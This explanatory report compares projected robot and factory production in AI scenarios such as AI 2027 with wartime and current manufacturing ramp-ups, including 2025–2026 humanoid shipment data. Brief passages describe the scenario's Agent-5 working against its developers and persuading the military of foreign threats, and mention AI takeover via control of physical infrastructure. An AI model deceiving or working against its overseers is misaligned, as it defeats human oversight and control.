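# Robot and factory build-out rates in AI scenarios compared with historical manufacturing ramp-ups

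## What is an industrial explosion, and how is the speed of a production ramp measured?

An industrial explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in physical production, which would begin once machines can do the work of making more machines. It has never happened. The idea comes from researchers who study what advanced AI could do to the economy, and it starts from the fact that factories need people. A workshop that buys twice as many lathes makes twice as many parts only if it also finds the machinists to run them.

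*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very fast AI progress, argues that a shortage of workers has kept the world's stock of machines from growing explosively. Machines and workers complement each other, so workers run short as machines accumulate. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment, because nobody would be free to staff many more factories. If robots under AI control could mine the ore, machine the parts, assemble more robots and build the next factory, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth, and each year's output could add to the next year's capacity.

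Both works describe growth in physical goods rather than GDP, because machine-made goods would become so cheap that GDP would not reflect much of the increase.

### The three stages

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide an industrial explosion into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. They published this as a "rough research note" through the research organisation Forethought, and they consider the division tentative.

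Under AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work while AI systems do the thinking. A worker might wear a camera and a microphone so that an AI system can watch her and advise her on her task. The system also uses recordings of the whole workforce to find better ways of running the plant. This needs no new machinery, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it first, but the gains are limited because a person can only work so efficiently. Their rough guess is a one-time gain of about tenfold in physical output, part of it from office workers who move into manual jobs. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, and doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly.

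Autonomous robot factories also replace human physical labor. Robots gradually take over physical tasks, while people keep the jobs where they still have an advantage, until robots do everything, including making robots. Davidson and Hadshar picture a set of factories that can reproduce itself only as a whole, with each factory producing parts for machines that produce parts for other machines. Many of the early robots might be humanoids (robots with a roughly human shape, legs or a mobile base, and arms), because they fit equipment designed for people. Purpose-built machines would probably do better later.

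Nanotechnology, in this scheme, means atomic-scale machines that can build a very wide range of structures. The argument for it is that small things copy themselves faster than large ones. Bacteria multiply faster than bigger organisms, and a small object has more surface area relative to its volume, so it can take in more material relative to its weight. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call this stage "atomically precise manufacturing". No factory of the past century is comparable.

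Readers on LessWrong disputed the order. Some thought that a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, would go almost straight to nanotechnology, so robot factories would matter little. Another thought that general-purpose robots might already be at work in large numbers before AI gets that far, much as Tesla's cars are already on the road and lack only better driving software. This second possibility matters more for production rates, because the ramp would start with millions of capable robot bodies instead of a few thousand. Another objection was that factories need inputs to build more factories, and the prices of energy and raw materials would jump. Davidson and Hadshar guess that substitution, efficiency and better mining would overcome such shortages, as they have before, but they list the question as one for further research.

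They also expect the industrial explosion to start later and run slower than the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. A developer that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies of it, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot design would still need years to make its first few million robots, and people would have to help build the early ones. For that reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a fairly gradual start.

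*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, covers only this early stretch. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots. Past ramp-ups, the periods in which a product went from small numbers to large-scale production, are direct evidence about this stretch but weaker evidence about what happens once robots build robots.

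### Why the speed matters

Binder argues that the speed of growth matters partly because it determines how much a head start helps. When production doubles roughly every 30 years, as in recent history, a country two years ahead of its rival makes about 5% more. If production doubled every year, a country with the same lead would make four times as much as its rival, which could decide a war.

With a constant doubling time, the fourfold gap would stay fourfold. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers accelerating growth, where each doubling takes less time than the one before. The larger economy then also grows faster, so its share of the world total keeps rising. The main objection is that other countries can copy what the leader invents. Davidson, the author, finds this objection fairly convincing. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country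 could outgrow everyone else, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

Davidson and Hadshar add three reasons that have less to do with rival states. Research that depends on laboratories and test rigs may not speed up until industry does. More power stations and chip plants would help AI grow further. Many of the ways an AI system might overthrow humanity depend on its controlling physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion would bring that danger closer.

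### Output, stock and stated capacity

Writers on this subject use "doubling" for several quantities, including output, the number of units made in a year, and stock, the number of working units at a given time. In 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the stock of industrial robots rose 9% to 5 million, while factories installed more than 600,000 new ones, 11% more than the year before. A 9% rise to 5 million is a gain of about 410,000, so roughly 200,000 older robots must have dropped out of the count during the year.

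A plant's stated capacity is the yearly output its owner designed it for or announced, which can differ greatly from what the plant actually makes. RoboFab, the humanoid factory of the American company Agility Robotics, has a stated target of 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière put its actual production at around 150 to 500. Adding up company announcements therefore gives total stated capacity, which may be many times real output.

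Output and stock can also double at quite different speeds, especially early in a ramp. Suppose a new kind of robot goes on sale, makers double their output every year, and no robot wears out. The table shows how the stock grows both when no earlier robots exist and when 10,000 older robots are already at work.

| Year | Output | Stock, starting from none | Growth in the year | Stock, starting from 10,000 | Growth in the year |
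|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 11,000 | 1.10x |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3.00x | 13,000 | 1.18x |
| 3 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 2.33x | 17,000 | 1.31x |
| 4 | 8,000 | 15,000 | 2.14x | 25,000 | 1.47x |
| 5 | 16,000 | 31,000 | 2.07x | 41,000 | 1.64x |
| 6 | 32,000 | 63,000 | 2.03x | 73,000 | 1.78x |

Output grows at the same rate in both cases, but the stock that started from nothing grows faster than output, and the stock with a legacy of old machines grows more slowly. If output kept doubling every year, both stocks would approach that rate and the distinction would eventually stop mattering, but it does matter in the first few years. Davidson and Hadshar measure speed by the robot doubling time, which is how long the world's stock of robots takes to double. Denain and Rivière's growth rates, like most records of aircraft or car production, are for output. Comparing the two measures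 without a conversion can make a ramp look either too fast or too slow.

The whole economy is a third quantity, and it grows more slowly than either of the others. Binder expects the automated sector to grow rapidly from close to zero, but overall production to take several years to double because the new sector starts as a small part of the total.

### Annual multipliers and doubling times

Historians of industry usually have one production figure per year, so the natural measure is the annual multiplier: one year's output divided by the previous year's. Call it m. If growth continues at the same pace, output after t years is m^t times what it was. Setting m^t equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time in years, ln 2 / ln m, and multiplying by 12 turns it into months:

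doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln m

The numerator is always about 8.32. For a multiplier of 1.25, ln m is 0.223, and the doubling time is 8.32 / 0.223, or about 37 months. For a multiplier of 2.8, ln m is 1.03 and the doubling time is about 8 months. These are Denain and Rivière's figures for American fighter planes before and after the shock of the Second World War.

| Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
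|---|---|
| 1.1 | 87 months |
| 1.25 | 37 months |
| 1.5 | 21 months |
| 2 | 12 months |
| 2.8 | 8 months |
| 4 | 6 months |
| 10 | 3.6 months |

The multiplier and the doubling time do not change in proportion. Raising the multiplier from 1.25 to 2.8 increases it 2.2 times but cuts the doubling time to less than a quarter. Denain and Rivière describe the effect of a demand shock (a sudden, large rise in what buyers or governments want) as a ratio between multipliers. A reader who took their "2.2 times" to mean that the doubling time halves would greatly underestimate the change.

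Some theoretical work instead uses a continuous growth rate r, for which the doubling time in years is ln 2 / r. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical analysis that draws on government tables of what each industry buys from the others, quotes rates such as 0.8 per year. Because growth compounds continuously, a rate of 0.8 means growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year, not by 80%, and doubling in a little over 10 months.

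### The small-base problem

A doubling time doesn't measure how much has to be built. If one robot maker produces 500 humanoids a year and another produces 500,000, and each doubles its output in a year, both have an annual multiplier of 2. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory yields about 0.09 robots a year per square foot of floor. At that rate, the small maker needs another 5,600 square feet, about the area of two tennis courts, which it could probably rent. The large maker needs another 5.6 million square feet, roughly the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, along with the machines, suppliers and trained staff to fill it.

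Extrapolation makes the problem worse. Output that doubles every six months grows about 4,100-fold in six years. At that rate, production of 500 robots a year would grow to about 2 million, fewer than the number of cars made worldwide each year, while production of 500,000 would grow to about 2 billion, or one new robot a year for every four people alive. A fast early doubling time is evidence that people want a product and that manufacturers can increase output, but it cannot show that the pace will last once each doubling requires new factories and suppliers.

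### How factories expand

A manufacturer that needs more factory space has two main options. Conversion means refitting an existing factory to make a different product, as carmakers did when they switched to military vehicles in the Second World War. A new-build factory is built on an empty site, which takes longer in most countries but lets engineers design the production line for the product from the start.

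An experience curve is the regular drop in unit cost, or in labour per unit, with each doubling of cumulative production (everything made so far, not just this year's output). For solar panels, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the drop in price at around 20% per doubling, so the price halves after about three doublings. Costs can fall quickly when an industry starts from a small base, because each doubling takes fewer units. If the world has made a billion units of something, the next doubling takes another billion, but if it has made only 100,000, the next doubling takes just 100,000 more, and the industry can go through several doublings in a few years.

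At any moment, one input usually limits output, and this is called the binding input. Suppose a company has the floor space and workers to assemble 100,000 robots a year but can buy joints for only 60,000. It will make 60,000, and a second assembly plant would add nothing. A component ceiling applies the same idea to the whole world. It is the number of robots that could be built each year if the entire current supply of one part went into robots. The practical limit is lower because other industries will keep buying the part. Ceilings also rise as suppliers expand. Once the company can buy joints for 150,000 robots a year, its assembly capacity becomes the binding input.

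## How many robots, and how soon, do the scenarios assume?

Few AI scenarios give a figure for robot production. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most specific, a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The scenario, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over its AI research during 2027.

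The story has two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI system that its researchers suspect of working against them. In the slowdown ending, it shuts that system down and builds safer ones. The authors meant both as guesses about what would happen, and they recommend neither.

### A million robots a month

In the race ending, an AI system called Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field by mid-2028. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments then set up special economic zones, where they waive the usual regulations and let AI plan production. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs work in the new factories.

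Agent-5 instructs these workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. AI 2027 cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the researcher Carl Shulman for this idea. The build-up therefore begins in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI-directed human labour. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods and some makes weapons, but most of it builds more manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million new robots a month.

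A million robots a month is 12 million a year, and the zones only reach that rate in the last weeks of 2028. If output rose in a straight line from zero at the start of July to a million a month at the end of December, the zones would have built about 3 million robots by then. If it rose exponentially, they would have built fewer.

The race ending doesn't define "robot", give a number of factories or workers, or specify whether the million a month is one country's output or the combined output of America and China. The definition matters most because it determines the starting point. A million a month is about 20 times the rate at which factories installed industrial robots in 2025. Humanoids start from a much smaller base. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd estimated in January 2025 that manufacturers made perhaps 10,000 a year. If the million were all humanoids, output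 would have to rise 1,200-fold.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also give a doubling time, but it covers the zones' whole economy, not just robots. That economy would double in about a year if the zones had to supply themselves with everything, which is consistent with their observation that a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. The actual doubling time is shorter because the zones can trade with the ordinary economy. Trade helps most at the beginning, when there is plenty of existing equipment to buy, and less once the zones need more than the human economy can supply.

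AI 2027 gives no robot counts after 2028 in its race ending. By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded and new ones open around the world, and by early 2030 the robot economy has filled all of them and large parts of the ocean. An appendix gives a rough idea of the growth this would take. It describes economic growth accelerating by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 32, over a few years. It assumes that today's economy doubles roughly every 20 years, so at the faster pace it would double about every 7.6 months.

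If robot output also doubled every 7.6 months, it would rise from 1 million a month at the end of 2028 to about 3 million a month a year later. The zones would build about 22 million robots in 2029, or about one for every 370 people. It is hard to see how that many robots could fill large parts of the ocean. Either growth in the last year of the story must be much faster than the appendix suggests, or most of what fills the space must be factories and solar panels. The authors think a robot economy might eventually double in weeks, as some plants and insects do, but they don't say when.

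### The slowdown ending is faster

The robots arrive sooner in AI 2027's slowdown ending than in its race ending. America and China announce their special economic zones in February 2028, two months before superintelligence arrives in this ending. AI 2027 starts from the American car industry, which builds about a million cars a month, and says that converting 10% of the industry's factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. This assumes one robot for each car. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and could buy the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares.

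In the scenario, OpenBrain begins the conversion, and robot production is projected to reach a million units a month by the middle of the year, ten times the previous figure. The scenario gives no source for the other 900,000. At one robot per car, a million a month would take as much factory capacity as the American car industry has.

A broad definition of "robot" may close part of the gap. According to one footnote, the million covers all the new kinds of robot, including general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialized assembly-line equipment. According to another, many of the new robots cannot move around and are really machine tools. A self-driving car from an existing car plant could apparently count toward the million too, and the plant would need much less conversion than it would to make humanoids. Readers cannot work out from the story how many humanoids it assumes.

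The scenario also gives no starting number of robots. By 2027, Tesla and several other companies have already built "large fleets of robots" and the factories to make them. The scenario doesn't confirm that output reaches the projected million. The zones are running by May 2028, but there are still too few robots to take everyone's job, and the Pentagon gets them first. In October, the number of robots and factories is still growing exponentially, though an arms treaty has slowed the military build-up.

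The two endings reach a million robots a month about six months apart, and the ending with the more cautious company gets there first. This suggests the figure was chosen as a plausible order of magnitude, not calculated with a model that tracks factories, parts and workers.

### What "five times faster" means

Kokotajlo and colleagues base the build-up on the wartime conversion of American car factories, for which the government also redirected raw materials and transport. They expect superintelligent management to speed this up, and write in a footnote, "Our story depicts the conversion process going about 5x faster." They call this a reasonable guess for a conversion organized by a million superintelligences, even allowing for bottlenecks, but say they are very uncertain. Their main reason is that AI systems could instruct every worker and track every supplier at the same time.

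The claim is about converting existing factories, and doesn't cover new-build factories or the later period in which robots build most of the new capacity. It also leaves unclear how much faster output would grow. The most natural reading is that the whole wartime ramp-up would repeat in a fifth of the time. At Denain and Rivière's annual wartime multiplier of 2.8 for American fighters, output would then multiply by 2.8^5, or about 172, in one year. Alternatively, the annual multiplier itself could be five times larger, which gives 14. Or the factor might shorten only the wait before a converted factory makes its first robot, and leave growth after that unchanged.

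### Later start dates

*AI 2027*'s authors have since changed their dates for advanced AI. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario's website explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do) when they published it. Their medians, the years by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in to delay it. Hamamoto (2026) writes in *What Is AI 2040?* that the year AI research would become fully automated without intervention moved from 2027 to 2030.

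Part of that three-year shift comes from a change of lead author. Hamamoto explains that Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing the first scenario, and Thomas Larsen's was 2030 when he started the second. By the time the team finished *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, while his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. Kokotajlo now expects events to move somewhat faster than the second scenario depicts.

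These dates are for AI, not robots. If everything else in the race ending stayed the same, a three-year delay would move production of a million robots a month to the end of 2031. The ramp-up might then be a little easier, because ordinary robot makers would have three more years to expand first.

### A billion robots a year

Todd's estimate was much larger. He wrote that once robots were good enough to do many physical jobs, production might reach a billion a year, perhaps in under five years. This would be done by converting the world's car factories, which handle enough material by weight to make about that many humanoids. He added that it could take much longer, and that other inputs, such as a particular sensor, might run short. He also noted that anyone who had followed Carl Shulman's work would find little new in the argument.

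His other reason for the figure of a billion was demand. Humanoids cost about $100,000 each when he wrote. If their cost followed the same experience curve as solar panels, a thousandfold increase in production would bring the price down to about $10,000. A humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car, so he thought the price might eventually fall to $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement stayed expensive. With electricity and maintenance included, a robot would then cost less than $1 an hour to run, and possibly less than 20 cents. Since billions of people do physical work, he expected demand to quickly reach about a billion robots a year, and thought it might eventually reach 10 billion.

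Todd's estimate depends on robots that can replace workers. Its five years start when robots reach that point, so it has no calendar date. He expects early robots to perform poorly, which would keep demand lower, and he mentions that a public backlash could keep robots out of many uses.

Todd also considered slower growth. Tesla more than doubled its car production in many years, but it would take 17 years of annual doubling to get from 10,000 robots to a billion. Many large companies have sustained growth of 30% a year, which he treated as a lower bound. The table shows the growth in output that each period requires.

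| Years to go from 10,000 to 1 billion robots a year | Annual multiplier | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 22 days |
| 5 | 10 | 3.6 months |
| 17 | 2 | 12 months |
| 44 | 1.3 | 32 months |

Kokotajlo replied to the post with what he called wild guesses. He first imagined a world without superintelligence in which governments wanted humanoids as badly as they had wanted weapons in the Second World War. From a quick look at the data, he thought combat aircraft output had at first grown tenfold in one to two years, then roughly doubled each year. He suggested that humanoid production might therefore grow tenfold a year "for a couple years," and asked whether that meant a billion a year after five years.

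The two statements conflict. Output can rise from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years only if it grows tenfold every year. If it grew tenfold for two years and then doubled every year, it would reach a million a year after two years and a billion after 12. Todd noticed the problem and answered that tenfold growth for five years running sounded like a lot, and that the wartime economy hadn't quite managed it. He had expected profit margins of 90–99% to draw in huge investment, but conceded that incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the war.

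Kokotajlo's second guess assumed that superintelligences direct the whole process and governments waive regulations. In that case, he expected production to reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, with most of them much more sophisticated than today's. He found it easier to imagine a faster ramp than a slower one. Going from five years to one is a fivefold speed-up, the same as in the footnote, and Todd agreed that a further speed-up of that size sounded plausible. In his post, Todd had guessed that superintelligence could make the ramp 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history.

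How fast output would have to grow in that year depends on how many robots the world was already making. Output would have to double every 22 days if it started at 10,000 robots a year, and about every eight weeks even if it started at 10 million.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published that April, has far fewer robots. In the race ending, robot output is 12 million a year about 13 months after Agent-5 arrives, roughly one-eightieth of the billion in his reply. If output then doubled every 7.6 months, it would not pass a billion a year until around the end of 2032.

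Another participant in the exchange asked whether current robots should count at all. If they are too clumsy for the jobs that limit robot production, the starting point is close to zero, and people might need more than a decade to reach 10,000 good robots a year. The answer was that software had been the main obstacle, and that a factory robot could still be useful if it worked slowly at some tasks, had to stay plugged in and wore out after a year.

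A short working life would reduce the number of robots in use. Todd assumes that a robot working around the clock lasts three years, so production of a billion a year would eventually keep 3 billion in use. If robots lasted only one year, the same production would keep 1 billion in use.

### Slower and less definite scenarios

The AI Futures Project describes its second scenario as a recommendation, so governments in it restrain the robot build-up. In Hamamoto's summary, robot production takes off in 2032, and manufacturers pay for robot permits, which help fund a payment to citizens. AI systems and robots do about 20% of all work, measured by economic value, in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. These figures include work done by software, so they cannot be converted into a number of robots.

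According to one of the scenario's footnotes, which a reader quoted under the announcement, world GDP grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, and would grow more without the "severe limits" on AI progress and robot production that governments negotiate. That is a doubling about every 16 months. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains that the limits are partly meant to prevent another arms race. If America grew 150% a year and China 100%, America's economy would be about nine times as large as China's after a decade, and America could easily crush China. The governments therefore confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor.

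In a scenario by the writer L Rudolf L, which runs to 2040, industry on Mars is on course to cover the planet by 2055. Kokotajlo calculated that equipment covering one square mile would need about 25 doublings to cover Mars, and he thought a robotic factory with slightly better technology than today's could double in about a year. He still considered the scenario too slow. He expected that within a year or two, superintelligence would produce a robot economy that doubles in a week or less, about as fast as grass grows.

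Two other scenarios describe robots mainly by what they can do. In *Android Dreams*, the first AI-controlled robot replaces a human worker by 2026, after its maker trains it to sort packages at 80% of human performance, and robots account for half of world GDP by 2045. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, household robots are about as reliable and widespread in 2028–2030 as Waymo's driverless taxis were in 2025. These milestones depend on software and customers as much as on factories, and they could be reached at a wide range of production rates.

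A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gave a slower estimate of 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots, partly because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time. The gap between this estimate and Todd's is larger than it looks, because this one counts the total number of robots rather than the number made each year.

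The table lists the main estimates. Several have no calendar date and start from an event, such as the arrival of superintelligence.

| Source | Start | Target | Years allowed | Robots counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Mid-2028 | 1 million a month | About 0.5 | "New robots," kind not stated |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | February 2028 | 1 million a month (projected) | About 0.4 | All new kinds, including vehicles and factory equipment |
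| Todd, converted car factories | Robots can do many human jobs | 1 billion a year | Perhaps under 5 | Humanoids |
| Todd, two-fold growth a year | Output of 10,000 a year | 1 billion a year | 17 | Humanoids |
| Kokotajlo's reply, human management | Early 2025, as an illustration | 1 billion a year | 5 | Humanoids |
| Kokotajlo's reply, superintelligent management | Arrival of superintelligence | 1 billion a year | About 1 | Humanoids, mostly better than today's |
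| AI Futures Project, second scenario | 2032 | About 85% of work by value | 3 | Robots and AI software together |
| *Android Dreams* | 2026 | Half of world GDP | 19 | AI-controlled robots |
| Asterisk participant | Working prototype | Stock of 100 million to 1 billion | 10–20 | Humanoids |

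## How many robots are made today, and how fast is output growing?

Denain and Rivière estimated 2025 output for five types of robot, which provides a baseline for these targets. They calculated each doubling time from the trend in output between 2022 and 2025. The last column converts the doubling times into annual multipliers.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of output | Annual multiplier |
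|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29 |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22 |

Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one. Quadruped output grew from a few thousand to 81,000 because customers wanted the machines for inspection, security and surveillance. Prices also fell sharply. Chinese makers, led by Unitree with about 40% of the world market, undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models now cost around $1,600. Most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

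Denain and Rivière calculate that if these trends continued to 2031, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These must be running totals of robots made, because the doubling times imply much lower yearly output (about 73 million drones a year by 2031, for example). Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid figure much more speculative than the others.

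The estimate for arms is close to the industry's own count, the International Federation of Robotics' figure of more than 600,000. That figure is at least 5% higher, but it covers robots installed rather than made. The federation's growth rate of 11% gives a doubling time of about 80 months instead of 98. At either rate, this mature industry takes seven or eight years to double its output.

### Humanoid output in 2026

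Humanoid output has grown several-fold since early 2025, but estimates for 2025 differ. The research firm Omdia counted roughly 13,000 shipments worldwide, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives 16,000 installations, the same figure as Denain and Rivière, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) puts shipments above 18,000. China's industry ministry estimated that Chinese companies alone made about 20,000, according to Gasgoo's *116,000 New Enterprises Added in First Half* (2026).

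Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 differ more widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three: 19,100 worldwide from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 worldwide from Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone from a Chinese industry alliance. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports IDC's count of nearly 25,000 worldwide. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the highest count, from a Chinese industry committee, of more than 40,000 shipments for China, or 97% of the world total. The ministry also gives a figure above 40,000, but for robots made rather than shipped.

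This gap likely arises because the counts use different definitions of a humanoid or because the lower ones miss many small makers. Unsold stock probably explains little of it. AgiBot, a Shanghai company and the largest maker, produced about 10,000 humanoids in the six months to June and shipped 9,700 in the first half of the year.

The sources agree more closely on growth. Counterpoint reports that shipments nearly quadrupled from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, a doubling time of about six months. IDC reports a 432% rise, or a factor of 5.3, which is a doubling time of five months. The ministry expects Chinese output to pass 100,000 in all of 2026, five times the 2025 figure.

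More recent figures suggest that growth may have slowed a little. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. Shipments therefore averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half. The midpoints of the first half and the third quarter are about four and a half months apart, so shipments were doubling roughly every eight months. One quarter is limited evidence, but Denain and Rivière also expected a slowdown, to a doubling time of about nine months by the end of 2027.

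The investment bank Morgan Stanley still had to raise its forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) forecasts more than 50,000 worldwide. After the third quarter, makers needed to ship only another 12,000 to reach that total. IDC forecasts 510,000 shipments in 2030, with average growth of nearly 95% a year. At that rate, output would double about once a year, half as fast as in Denain and Rivière's trend.

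### The main makers

Two Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. According to Counterpoint, AgiBot accounted for 43% of shipments in the first half of 2026 and Unitree for 31%, or more than 7,000 robots. Galbot was next with about 1,100, followed by UBTECH with about 1,000 and Leju with 650. Smart Analytics Global has lower numbers for the two leaders, 8,400 for AgiBot and 5,900 for Unitree, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

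AgiBot's output has grown unevenly. The company took more than two years to make its first 5,000 robots and six months to make the next 10,000, its supply-chain chief said in China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). He attributed much of the speedup to new suppliers with experience of large-scale manufacturing, many of them from the car industry. By September, AgiBot had made 20,000 robots, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The latest 5,000 took three months or a little longer, so production was no faster than in the first half of the year.

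In July, AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots during 2026. It made about 15,000 in the first nine months, so it would have to make about 25,000 more in the last three to reach even the bottom of that range. UBTECH raised its 2026 guidance for its Walker S series of industrial humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

### Production, shipments, orders and capacity

Announcements about robots may refer to production, shipments, orders or stated capacity. Shipments are robots sent to customers. Orders are buyers' commitments, which may cover several years of deliveries and may be cancellable. A company can state a capacity years before the corresponding production, shipments or orders.

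These measures differ widely for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. Chief executive Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would make 5,000 in 2025, but The Verge's *Tesla says production-ready Optimus robot is coming soon* described that target as unlikely to have been met. A table in Tesla's update for the second quarter of 2026 listed the Optimus lines in California and Texas as still under construction and gave no capacity for them. The table also included a warning that installed capacity differs from the current production rate.

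By September, Tesla was making several hundred Optimus robots a week, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). That was roughly ten times its output a few months earlier, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, but the company was still struggling to make the robots reliably. *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (Schurman, 2026) reported that Tesla's next target was 1,000 a week.

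In October, Tesla announced that early production of its Optimus robot had begun in Fremont, California, in space where it used to build cars. Tesla designed the line to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Musk expects to need at least another year to reach that rate, and to deliver the first robots to other companies around the end of 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). Tesla's third-quarter report gave no figures for Optimus production, orders or sales and left its capacity blank, as *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) pointed out on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

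If "several hundred" means about 400 a week, Tesla was making robots at a rate of about 21,000 a year, or 2% of the Fremont line's design capacity. It delivered none to other companies. Reaching 20,000 a week would take a fiftyfold increase, and to do that in one year Tesla would have to double its output about every two months.

Musk expects a slow ramp-up. He said on a Tesla earnings call that Optimus would be the company's hardest product yet to mass-produce, because everything in it is new. For electric cars, Tesla could buy wheels, mirrors and windshields from existing suppliers, but for Optimus it had to create a supply chain or make the parts itself.

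### Who buys humanoids

According to IDC, more than 85% of humanoids sold in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint, over 60% still went to entertainment and to data production and research, and about 19% went to service and guidance, such as work in shops. Manufacturing took 13%, and warehouses and logistics took 5%.

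Those last two shares come to about 4,000 robots in six months. In 2025, factories installed about 300,000 conventional industrial robots every six months, 75 times as many. Counterpoint had forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of humanoids in 2027. For that to happen, their combined share would have to quadruple within about a year. In the third quarter, however, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

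Smart Analytics Global has a very different breakdown, with over 70% of humanoids in industrial and commercial use. "Commercial" may well include robots that shops and theme parks rent to entertain customers, in which case the two firms could be describing much the same market.

Some robots are built partly to collect data that will make later robots useful. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. At 400 a week, that would take up all of its output for six months to a year. Makers can therefore increase output well before anyone has found profitable work for the robots.

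AgiBot's supply-chain chief likewise told China Daily that the main obstacle to large-scale adoption was finding commercially viable uses, not manufacturing capacity, though he also worried about chip supply. Li (2026) concluded in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that mass production had outpaced proven demand, and that the next test was whether the robots could work reliably and cheaply enough to justify the scale of production.

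Investment has also grown faster than sales. Gasgoo reports that investors put 93.5 billion yuan into Chinese companies working on AI for robots and other physical machines in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. AgiBot and Unitree, which together shipped about three-quarters of the world's humanoids, had combined revenue of about 3 billion yuan in the same period. The investment figure covers more than humanoids, but the gap is still very large. Makers with that much funding can keep increasing production for some time without many profitable customers.

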